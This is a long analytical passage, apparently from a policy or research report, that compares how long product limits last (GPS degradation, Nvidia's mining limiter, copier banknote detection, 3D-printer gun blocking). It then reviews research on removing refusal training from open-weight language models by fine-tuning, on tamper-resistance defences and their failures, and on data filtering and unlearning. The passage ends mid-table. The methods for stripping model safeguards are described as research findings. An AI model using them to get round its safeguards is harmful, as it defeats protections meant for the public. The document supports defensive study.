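The US military built the Global Positioning System for its own forces and let civilians use a less accurate signal. From 1990, under a policy called Selective Availability, it made that signal worse so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. The satellites broadcast slightly wrong information about the time and their positions, so a civilian receiver could be off by 100 metres.

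Here one organisation controlled every transmitter, which sounds like an ideal control point. But surveyors and sailors could correct the error with a second receiver at a known location. Suppose that this fixed station measures its distance from a satellite as m. Because it knows where it is, it can also calculate the true distance, d. It then broadcasts the correction

c = d − m

and any receiver nearby adds c to its own measurement. The deliberate error came from the satellite, so it was almost the same for both receivers and the correction cancelled it. Users could get within a few metres of their true position, better than the undegraded civilian signal would have allowed.

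By 1996 the US Coast Guard was broadcasting these corrections to ships, so one part of the government was spending money to undo the work of another. The military itself had turned the error off during the Gulf War because many of its soldiers were carrying civilian receivers. President Clinton ended the policy on 1 May 2000, after about ten years, and civilian accuracy improved as much as tenfold overnight. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region instead. In 2007 the government decided to leave the feature out of its next generation of satellites.

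### Graphics cards

In early 2021, gamers could not find graphics cards because miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who earned coins by doing huge numbers of calculations, were buying so many. Nvidia, which makes the chips, responded with the RTX 3060, a card meant to detect Ethereum mining and run it at half speed while handling everything else normally. Nvidia also sold separate processors for miners, so it had a commercial reason to divide the market.

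This was a narrow limit, and a single company, Nvidia, controlled the chip, its built-in software and the program that connected it to the rest of the computer. Nvidia said these components checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit. Within three weeks, it accidentally released a version of its own software that removed the limit. Nvidia extended a revised limit to other cards that spring. By August, a mining program could run the limited cards at about 70% of their full mining speed, up from half. In May 2022, about fourteen months after the first card went on sale, another program restored full speed on most of them.

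Miners kept trying to remove the limit because each card earned more without it, and only one programmer had to succeed for thousands of miners to download the result. Those who did not want to wait could buy cards from Nvidia's rival AMD, which had not imposed a limit. The limit lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining.

### Banknotes

Central banks worried about colour photocopiers in the 1990s because the machines let people with no printing skill make passable counterfeits. The banks persuaded copier manufacturers to build in a banknote detector. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed that a copier would not copy any page carrying a certain arrangement of five small circles, which he then found on the notes of several countries. Image software later included banknote detection too. Adobe acknowledged in 2004 that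 Photoshop would not open pictures of some banknotes because it contained detection code that a group of central banks had supplied without disclosing how it worked.

The limit has lasted for more than two decades, and most people never notice it. One reason is that the central banks design both the detector and the notes it detects. They can print a mark on every new note, and a forger who removes the mark makes a worse forgery. Hardly anyone needs a perfect copy of a banknote for an honest purpose, so false alarms do little harm, and an artist or publisher who does need a picture can ask the central bank for one.

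It is much less clear how many forgeries the detectors prevent. Digitally made notes rose from under 1% of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 to nearly 40% in 2002, when copiers had detectors but most image software did not. Professional counterfeiters can use printing presses, and free image programs such as GIMP contain no banknote detector. The detectors probably deter office workers tempted by a new copier, which was always their main purpose.

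### Guns from 3D printers

Several American states now want something similar for 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. American police sent federal authorities nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, though nobody knows how many were printed.

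New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in May 2026 that will ban the sale of printers without blocking technology, except to buyers with firearms industry licences. The law also bans the distribution of gun design files. Nobody has developed the blocking technology yet (The Reload, *New York Bans Digital Gun Files*, 2026). The requirement for printers will start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if a group of experts decides that blocking is not feasible.

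California's law, which passed in September, may never take effect. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), it bans the sale of 3D printers without blocking technology that meets a technical standard, which ASTM International, a private standards organisation, would first have to publish. The state's Department of Justice must start checking for a standard by July 2027, and would then have two years to issue rules. If there is still no standard in July 2029, the department can stop checking. The ban has no fixed starting date. An earlier version of the law would have started it in December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocking in order to make guns, but legislators removed both provisions. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reports that the final law also exempts existing machines.

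The proposed software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse anything too similar. Engineers and people in the industry disagree about whether this can work. ABC News quotes Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, who likens it to a phone app that identifies trees from photographs. An employee of Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, says the method is mature and ready to use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, says "it's not going to work", even though his association supports the laws. He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

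Stevenson (2026) is even more dismissive in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*. He argues that gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts, and that if the software allowed a model of a hand drill, designers would make their guns look like drills. He therefore expects ASTM never to publish a standard.

Physna and its critics may be talking about different tasks. Finding a known gun part in a library is much easier than recognising one that somebody has altered to avoid detection. Stevenson is probably right about the harder task, but a block on popular, unaltered files might still stop some people. Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored California's bill, cites an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. Someone like that might give up if his printer blocked the file, or he might download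 a disguised version shared by a more skilled designer, much as a novice can download an AI model after someone else has removed its safeguards.

Detecting gun parts on 3D printers looks harder than detecting banknotes on colour copiers. Central banks can put a mark on their notes, but people who design illegal guns will not add one to their files. Gun parts have to fit together and withstand an explosion, which restricts their shapes somewhat, but many legitimate machine parts have to meet similar demands. A handful of companies made most colour copiers, whereas many companies make 3D printers, and hobbyists build their own from ordinary components.

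### Conditions for a lasting limit

Four conditions seem to help a limit last: the target is narrow, so blocking it barely affects honest users; a few manufacturers control the product; most people who want to get around the limit are casual about it; and no foreign or unrestricted product does the same job. These conditions overlap with Sandberg's, since casual adversaries are a sign of weak demand and having few manufacturers is close to having one point of enforcement.

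Banknote detection comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Nvidia's limit is the most useful comparison, because it had a narrow target and a single manufacturer and still failed in little more than a year. That suggests that how determined the adversaries are matters more than the other conditions, at least where everyone can use a workaround that one person finds. Eight cases are not enough to be confident of this, particularly as they were not chosen at random. The table shows a rough judgement of each case.

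| Limit | Who imposed it, and where | How long it held | Narrow target? | Few manufacturers? | Casual adversaries? | No substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | US government, at the border | Free software escaped at once; exported browsers stayed weak until about 2000 | No | No | Some | No |
| Clipper chip | US government, in telephones | About a year until the workaround; abandoned within three | No | Yes | No | No |
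| DVD encryption | Film and electronics companies, in players | About three years | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes, until DeCSS |
| Denuvo | Game publishers, in each game | From an hour to years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPS error | US military, in the satellite signal | Ten years, with corrections available for much of that time | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ethereum mining limit | Nvidia, in graphics cards | Six months in part; about fourteen in full | Yes | Yes | No | No |
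| Banknote detection | Central banks, in copiers and image software | More than 20 years, still in use | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Gun-part blocking | New York and California, in 3D printers | Not yet in force | In purpose, but not in shape | No | Some | No |

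## Safeguards trained into a model, and what modification does to them

People who run an open-weight model can leave out any classifiers that its maker published with it, much as GIMP runs without the banknote detector that Photoshop has. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, which the model can't run without, so they can't leave it out in the same way. But anyone who has the weights can change them again, and the changes that make a model refuse have so far been easy to reverse.

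### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict trillions of these pieces. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A model trained on thousands of articles about computer security will have learned something about ransomware, and at this point it is unlikely to refuse questions about it.

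Refusal training comes later, when the maker pairs harmful requests with polite refusals and trains the model to give those answers. Often the maker also asks people to compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and trains the model to write more like the ones they prefer. The model then becomes likely to refuse a request for ransomware that it would once have answered with code. This training changes which answer the model tends to give, but leaves in place most of what it would need to write the code.

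Fine-tuning can shift that tendency back because it works in the same way. If θ stands for the model's weights, fine-tuning looks for a change Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ −log p(answer | request; θ + Δ)

The sum runs over the new training examples, and p is the probability that the model would give the example's answer to the example's request. An answer with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum and one with a probability of 50% adds only 0.7, so training lowers the sum by making the answers in the examples more probable. Unless some of the examples contain refusals, nothing in the sum helps preserve the model's tendency to refuse.

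### Losing safeguards by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much fine-tuning it took to undo the refusals of two models, a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune. They gave each model 330 harmful requests of kinds that the makers' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

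Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, raised the share of its answers that got the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples, and to about 80% with fifty. None of the test requests were among the examples, so the models had mostly stopped refusing, rather than just memorised a few bad answers. The makers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the refusals in, and Qi and colleagues concluded that this training makes "relatively surface-level changes".

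They also fine-tuned the models on popular collections of harmless examples, as an ordinary customer might. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday requests with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The table shows what share of the models' answers to harmful requests got the worst rating.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
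| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues offered two explanations but didn't test them. The model may forget its earlier training as its weights change, as happens with many other skills. Or the new examples, in which the model always does what the user wants, may teach it to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. Adding refusals to the training data helped, but only partly. With 250 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was no lower. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model for customers can require added refusals, whereas the maker of an open-weight model can only recommend them.

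These losses are easy to miss. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its X-ray images will check whether the model reads X-rays better, but probably won't check whether it has become more likely to write ransomware when asked. Qi and colleagues gave the example of a school that adapts a model into a tutor and assumes the original safeguards still work.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that harmless fine-tuning still weakens the safeguards of newer models. After such training, one version of Llama 3 had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers searched for the settings that did the most damage, so typical accidental damage is probably milder.

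### Training against a simulated attack

Better instructions and testing might prevent accidents, but deliberate removal is harder to prevent. Researchers have tried to build tamper resistance, which means safeguards that hold up against people who can change the weights. The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) described in the preprint *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mainly wanted to stop a version of Llama 3 from answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, even after an attacker had fine-tuned it on the relevant material.

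TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For weapons knowledge, this safeguard scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text, meaning the numbers that its layers pass to one another as it reads. A training program then repeats the following steps:

1. It makes a copy of the model and attacks the copy, fine-tuning it on hazardous text for 64 steps. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights.
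2. It measures how much of the safeguard the attacked copy has lost, and estimates which change to the original weights would have reduced the loss.
3. It estimates which change would keep the original model good at ordinary text.
4. It applies a mixture of the two changes to the original model and discards the copy.

For weapons knowledge the program goes through this loop 750 times. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

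λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many different attacks. L_TR is the penalty for losing the safeguard, measured on a set of hazardous texts, D_TR. L_retain is the penalty for getting worse at ordinary texts, D_retain. The two λs are fixed numbers that set how much each penalty counts. Tamirisa and colleagues weighted the first penalty three or four times as heavily as the second.

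Ordinary refusal training penalises harmful answers from the model at its current weights, θ. TAR applies its first penalty at attack(θ), so a model that is perfectly safe on release still receives a high penalty if 64 steps of fine-tuning undo its safeguard. Without the second penalty, the program could succeed by destroying the model. This penalty is the sum of the usual error in predicting ordinary text and the squared distance between the model's internal representations of that text and the ones it had before the loop began.

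The choice of L_TR made a large difference. An earlier method tried to maximise the attacker's prediction error, but in models trained that way the error was very high for the first few steps of an attack and low afterwards. TAR instead makes the attacked copy's next-word predictions as uncertain as possible. With this penalty, the defence held throughout the simulated attack.

The program also treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, because calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the outcome of a whole attack may not be feasible. This makes the training practical, but it means the program corrects only for an approximation of what an attacker would do.

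### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In their August 2024 preprint, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even with thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and reported tests against 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version they published in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, they claimed resistance to only hundreds of steps and reported 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

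TAR's published results were still better than those of earlier defences. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge closely related to weapons, where guessing would score about 25%. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. After the attacks, the model with TAR averaged 35.2%, and models with four other defences averaged between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered scores on questions about unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

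TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the model with TAR, compared with 72.5% against one with ordinary refusal training. The model with TAR was also worse at conversation.

Results varied widely around the average of 35.2%. Most of the 26 attacks on the biology safeguard barely raised the score, but six raised it above 50%, and the most successful one raised it to 68%, nearly the level of the undefended model. An attacker can try all 26 and use the one that works best.

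### Repeating the same attack

Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google independently tested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They also tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. The published TAR paper cites their work and acknowledges discussions with several of them.

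They first repeated the original attacks with the original software. The original tests had always used the training examples in the same order, so they ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples differently each time. The preprint had reported that two of three attacks on TAR's biology safeguard failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the new tests, the most successful of the five runs scored above 60% for all three attacks. The attacks lasted 1,000 steps, well within the number the preprint claimed TAR could withstand. RepNoise did no better, and in several settings the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

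The original figures were honest in the sense that Qi and colleagues could reproduce them. They were just one draw from a wide range, and an attacker can draw again. If an attack works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works one time in three has an 87% chance of working at least once in five attempts. A defence that stops two attempts in three, which sounds respectable in a paper, would therefore only make the attacker try a few more times.

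Qi and colleagues also found that attacks were more reliable with standard training software than with the software written for the original papers, and that small changes to the training settings made some attacks on TAR succeed consistently. They raised an early TAR model's score on the biology questions from about 25% to more than 45% without changing its weights, by putting the questions in the format of a normal chat and reading the full answers. A later version fixed this, but it also responded poorly to harmless questions about biology.

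They also found evidence that neither defence removes knowledge, although the designers of both had described them as doing so. If a model has lost knowledge, training it on something else should not bring it back. But RepNoise models largely recovered their ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and TAR models recovered most of their score on the weapons-related biology questions after training on texts that TAR was supposed to leave alone. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, which is a good argument for keeping it out of a model from the start, if a maker can do so without losing too much else.

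None of this proves that tamper resistance is impossible, and Qi and colleagues say that such defences may still make attacks harder. They mainly object to overly broad claims. They compare a model to a safe rated TL-15, which means that an expert with a particular set of common burglary tools needs at least 15 minutes to get in. A jeweller who knows the rating can have a guard check the safe more often than that. A hospital or regulator can't plan this way from a general claim that a model resists "tampering".

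### A common test for many defences

One problem was that each group tested its own defence in its own way. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply the same tests to every defence. They used nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to several deliberate attacks, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each combination of model and attack they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

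They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They also required the tampered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but were too incompetent to help anyone. One such model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

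All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, which Hossain and colleagues downloaded from the people who made them. The table compares two of these with the original Llama 3.

| Version of Llama 3 | Worst harmfulness after tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
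| CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless material apart, gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks. It did better against accidental weakening of the safeguards, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the original. TAR gave some protection against deliberate attacks, but the model lost more than half of its score before anyone had attacked it, which few users would accept. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

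Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models. On the two models for which the paper gives a comparison with the undefended level, four of the defences left average harmfulness under deliberate attack within 0.04 of that level. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still let harmfulness reach 0.70 or more. The seventh, TAR, lowered harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

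Some defences did much better when the attack was weak. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps, made only 2% of its training data harmful, and adjusted the settings of two defences to suit. Against this attack, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. The same defences failed against the full-strength attack. So the designers' favourable results may be accurate for the attackers they had in mind, such as a customer who fine-tunes a model on a data set with a few bad examples.

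TamperBench's models are small by current standards. A preliminary test on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, found them about as easy to tamper with, at harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93. The best open-weight models are larger still and take more hardware to fine-tune, but these results give no reason to think that size alone protects a model. The scores measure how willing a model is to answer and how specific its answers are, not how much it would help someone carry out a crime.

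### Training for longer

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, gave the attacker only one method but let it run for longer, whereas Hossain and colleagues had offered a choice of many. They surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them by aim. Some, including TAR and RepNoise, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn that behaviour but are meant to wreck its general ability in the process, making the model useless to the attacker.

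In both groups, the designers had to assume something about the attacker, such as how far the weights would move or how many steps the attack would last. TAR, for example, simulates attacks of 64 steps. Zloczower and colleagues argue that the protection should therefore wear off as an attacker trains past the point the designers allowed for. The defender could simulate longer attacks, but has to stop at some point and publish the weights, after which the attacker can train for as long as they choose.

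The tests covered six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, at three training speeds, for 72 runs in all. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The defences failed most clearly on Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, where all six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

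The count of 72 out of 72 is less damning than it sounds, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout. But VAA had already reduced Zephyr's score for general ability from 0.664 to 0.425, so it may be another defence that protects a model by making it worse. On a different model, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.241 while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is a poor result for the attacker too. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one data set, and did not test TAR. They also note that they had to stop their attack at some point, so they cannot say whether VAA would have protected Zephyr against a longer one.

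A defender can at least simulate longer attacks, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a way to do so at a reasonable cost. TAR runs new simulated attacks for every adjustment of the model, which becomes too expensive if the attacks are long. The newer method, PATCHER, runs one long attack, records the total change δ that it makes to the weights, and reuses δ for many adjustments. Each adjustment reduces

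α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is the model's error in giving safe answers. The first term measures this error after the attack and the second measures it before, and α sets the balance between them.

PATCHER beat the other defences in all nine of its main tests, which combined three sets of attack data with three sets of harmful requests. How much it helped depended heavily on the attack data. With one set, 18.2% of harmful requests on one benchmark succeeded, compared with 56% under ordinary safety training. With another, 71.4% succeeded, compared with 76.1%. The reductions of between 53% and 67.5% reported in the paper's abstract all come from the set where PATCHER did best. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine tests, though on a much smaller model than its designers had used.

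PATCHER looks like real progress against fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from its designers' own tests, and TAR's early results also looked good. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that, in several models, resistance to fine-tuning did not carry over to other kinds of tampering, some of which require fewer resources.

### Scoring the whole attack

Most of these tests compare a model before and after an attack. Two models that end up equally harmful may have held out for very different lengths of time, and it would be useful to have a measure of durability that reflects this. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, proposed one. They stop the attack every 100 steps, measure the model's safety and its capability, and multiply the two:

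score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

The safety score is the share of weapons-related biology questions the model gets wrong, and the capability score is its average accuracy on three general tests. The model's overall result is the area under the curve of these scores during the attack.

Suppose that capability stays at 0.8 while safety falls from 0.9 at the start to 0.6 halfway through and 0.2 at the end. The three scores are 0.72, 0.48 and 0.16. The trapezoid rule estimates the area by joining the points with straight lines. If the whole attack counts as one unit of time, each half has a width of 0.5, and the area is

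0.5 × (0.72 + 0.48)/2 + 0.5 × (0.48 + 0.16)/2 = 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46

which is also the average score over the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed's formula adds up the scores over all T steps and does not divide by T. With 500 steps, as in their tests, the same model would then score 230. Their published results lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must have rescaled time in some such way, although the formula does not show it.

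The measure gives a higher result when a model's score drops later. If the score falls suddenly from 0.72 to 0.16, the result is about 0.61 when the drop comes at step 400 and about 0.22 when it comes at step 50. A test of only the final score would rate the two cases the same.

However, multiplying safety by capability can give a dangerous model the same score as a harmless one. A model with a capability of 0.8 and a safety of 0.2 scores 0.16, and so does a weaker, safer model with those numbers reversed. The weaker model is much better for everyone except the attacker, and some defences aim for that result. The measure makes sense for a maker who wants the model to remain both safe and useful, but it does not measure how well the public is protected.

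Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which has no special defence against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358. They suggest that its carefully chosen training data may explain this. They also report that a version of Llama 3 with a defence called LAT outperformed the undefended Llama 3.1, by 0.321 to 0.316. That gap is too small to mean much, since changing a single training setting moved Llama 3.1's score by 0.022, and each test used only 100 questions.

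TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning the model got only about 8% of the biology questions right, when guessing would have given it about 25%. Its average capability was 0.144. With results this low, the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. The safety score may therefore exaggerate how much knowledge TAR destroyed, though the model was of little use either way.

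### What the resistance costs an attacker

Casper and colleagues reviewed this field in March 2026 and found the same gap between designers' claims and outside tests across many defences. Designers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples or training steps, but outsiders had confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

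Even a safeguard that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning may not be much of a barrier, because Casper and colleagues estimate that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle than the computing, but they say nobody knows how much it would slow an attacker.

A defence never needs to make tampering more expensive than training a new model. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because someone with that much money could train a model without safeguards. For a leading model, that cost is in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A defence that raised the cost of tampering from tens of dollars to a few million would be far from perfect, but it would put tampering out of reach of nearly everyone. No defence tested so far comes close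 to that. Even if one did, a single well-funded group could pay to remove the safeguards and then give the modified model away.

At present, these methods are more realistic as protection against accidents and half-hearted attempts to remove safeguards. CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning without a noticeable loss of general ability, and Booster stopped a weak attack on one model almost completely. A maker that publishes weights could reasonably use such a defence to protect clinics and schools, as long as it did not also rely on it to stop criminals.

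When deciding whether to release a model, a maker would do better to assume that someone will remove its refusals, and to test what it can do without them. Few makers have reported doing this. When they wrote, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose maker had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harm before release.

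## Leaving dangerous capabilities out before release

Once someone removes a model's refusals, its capabilities depend on what it learned in training. Tamper-resistant training tries to make dangerous knowledge already in the weights hard to recover, but so far the protection has been weak. A maker can instead leave the relevant texts out of the training data. Fine-tuning then has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an adversary has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes suitable texts as well as computing time.

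### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea in unusual detail. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some of the models saw all the text, and others saw a version without documents related to biological threats. The filter had two stages:

1. An existing AI model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% passed.
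2. A classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and rejected those it judged relevant.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5% of the documents there. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same amount.

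O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Random guessing gets 25% right, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

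The unfiltered model did not have a great deal to lose, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the standard questions. The same problem affects an experiment at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

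(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop, which is encouraging. But a fall of three percentage points in a model that was already scoring close to chance is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a highly capable one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

### Teaching the missing subject

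O'Brien and colleagues took models trained on filtered data and fine-tuned them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much. One of these was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text.

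A second experiment helps explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles chosen because they had nothing to do with biological threats. The filtered models did not improve at all on the biology questions, but the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their scores. This suggests that, as with TAR, the models with circuit breaking had never lost the knowledge.

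In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues ran four such attacks in about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the text they had first trained the model on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the safeguard with less than $100 of computing.

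Getting suitable data may be the bigger obstacle, as it is with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues note that the creators of WMDP reported spending over $200,000 on their data sets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how good the data has to be.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires the maker to decide what to leave out before training starts. The maker may discover a mistake only at the end of a long and expensive run, and correcting it can mean starting again. Unlearning avoids this problem by training a finished model to lose chosen knowledge. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject towards a random direction, while holding its representations of other subjects steady.

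In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. RMU initially made a model much worse at predicting medical text, but the model recovered almost as soon as fine-tuning began. For the largest model, an adversary needed 13 times as much medical text to undo their best filter as to undo RMU.

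Their best filter removes individual tokens. A web page about farming may contain two sentences on a disease, and a filter that judges whole documents has to keep both sentences or lose the page. Rathi and Radford replaced only the medical words with a blank marker. For the largest model, they compared the computing used to train it, C, with the amount C′ that an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well:

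slowdown = C / C′

The method of filtering seems to matter almost as much as the decision to filter. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30 times, while filtering tokens produced one of more than 7,000 times. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but not measurably worse in other sciences or the humanities. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as hard to undo as RMU, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found over circuit breaking.

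A model that knows no medicine can still learn to recognise medical questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, a token-filtered model refused twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. They suspect this is because familiar words are easy to tell from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

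### Confining knowledge to removable weights

All filters mislabel some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier could catch 98% of the relevant documents only at a setting where most of the documents it flagged were harmless. A looser setting would remove fewer harmless documents but let more dangerous ones through.

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried selective gradient masking, a method that tolerates such errors better. It developed from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which confined knowledge of virology to a small part of a model and then deleted that part. The newer method reserves a few units in every layer for the unwanted subject. How a text affects the model in training then depends on how a classifier has labelled it. The table shows this for a model meant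 to lose its knowledge of biology.

| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Updated | In use, but not updated |
| Labelled as something else | Switched off | Updated |
| Unlabelled | Updated | Updated |

After training, the maker sets the reserved weights to zero. The method works even if some biology text is unlabelled, because the reserved weights soon become the model's best predictors of biology, so further biology text mostly adjusts those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge still leaked into the other weights, using a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, or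 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. It needed 5% or 6% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability. The next table shows how much biology text an adversary needed to restore the removed knowledge.

| How the model lost its biology | Tokens of biology needed to restore it |
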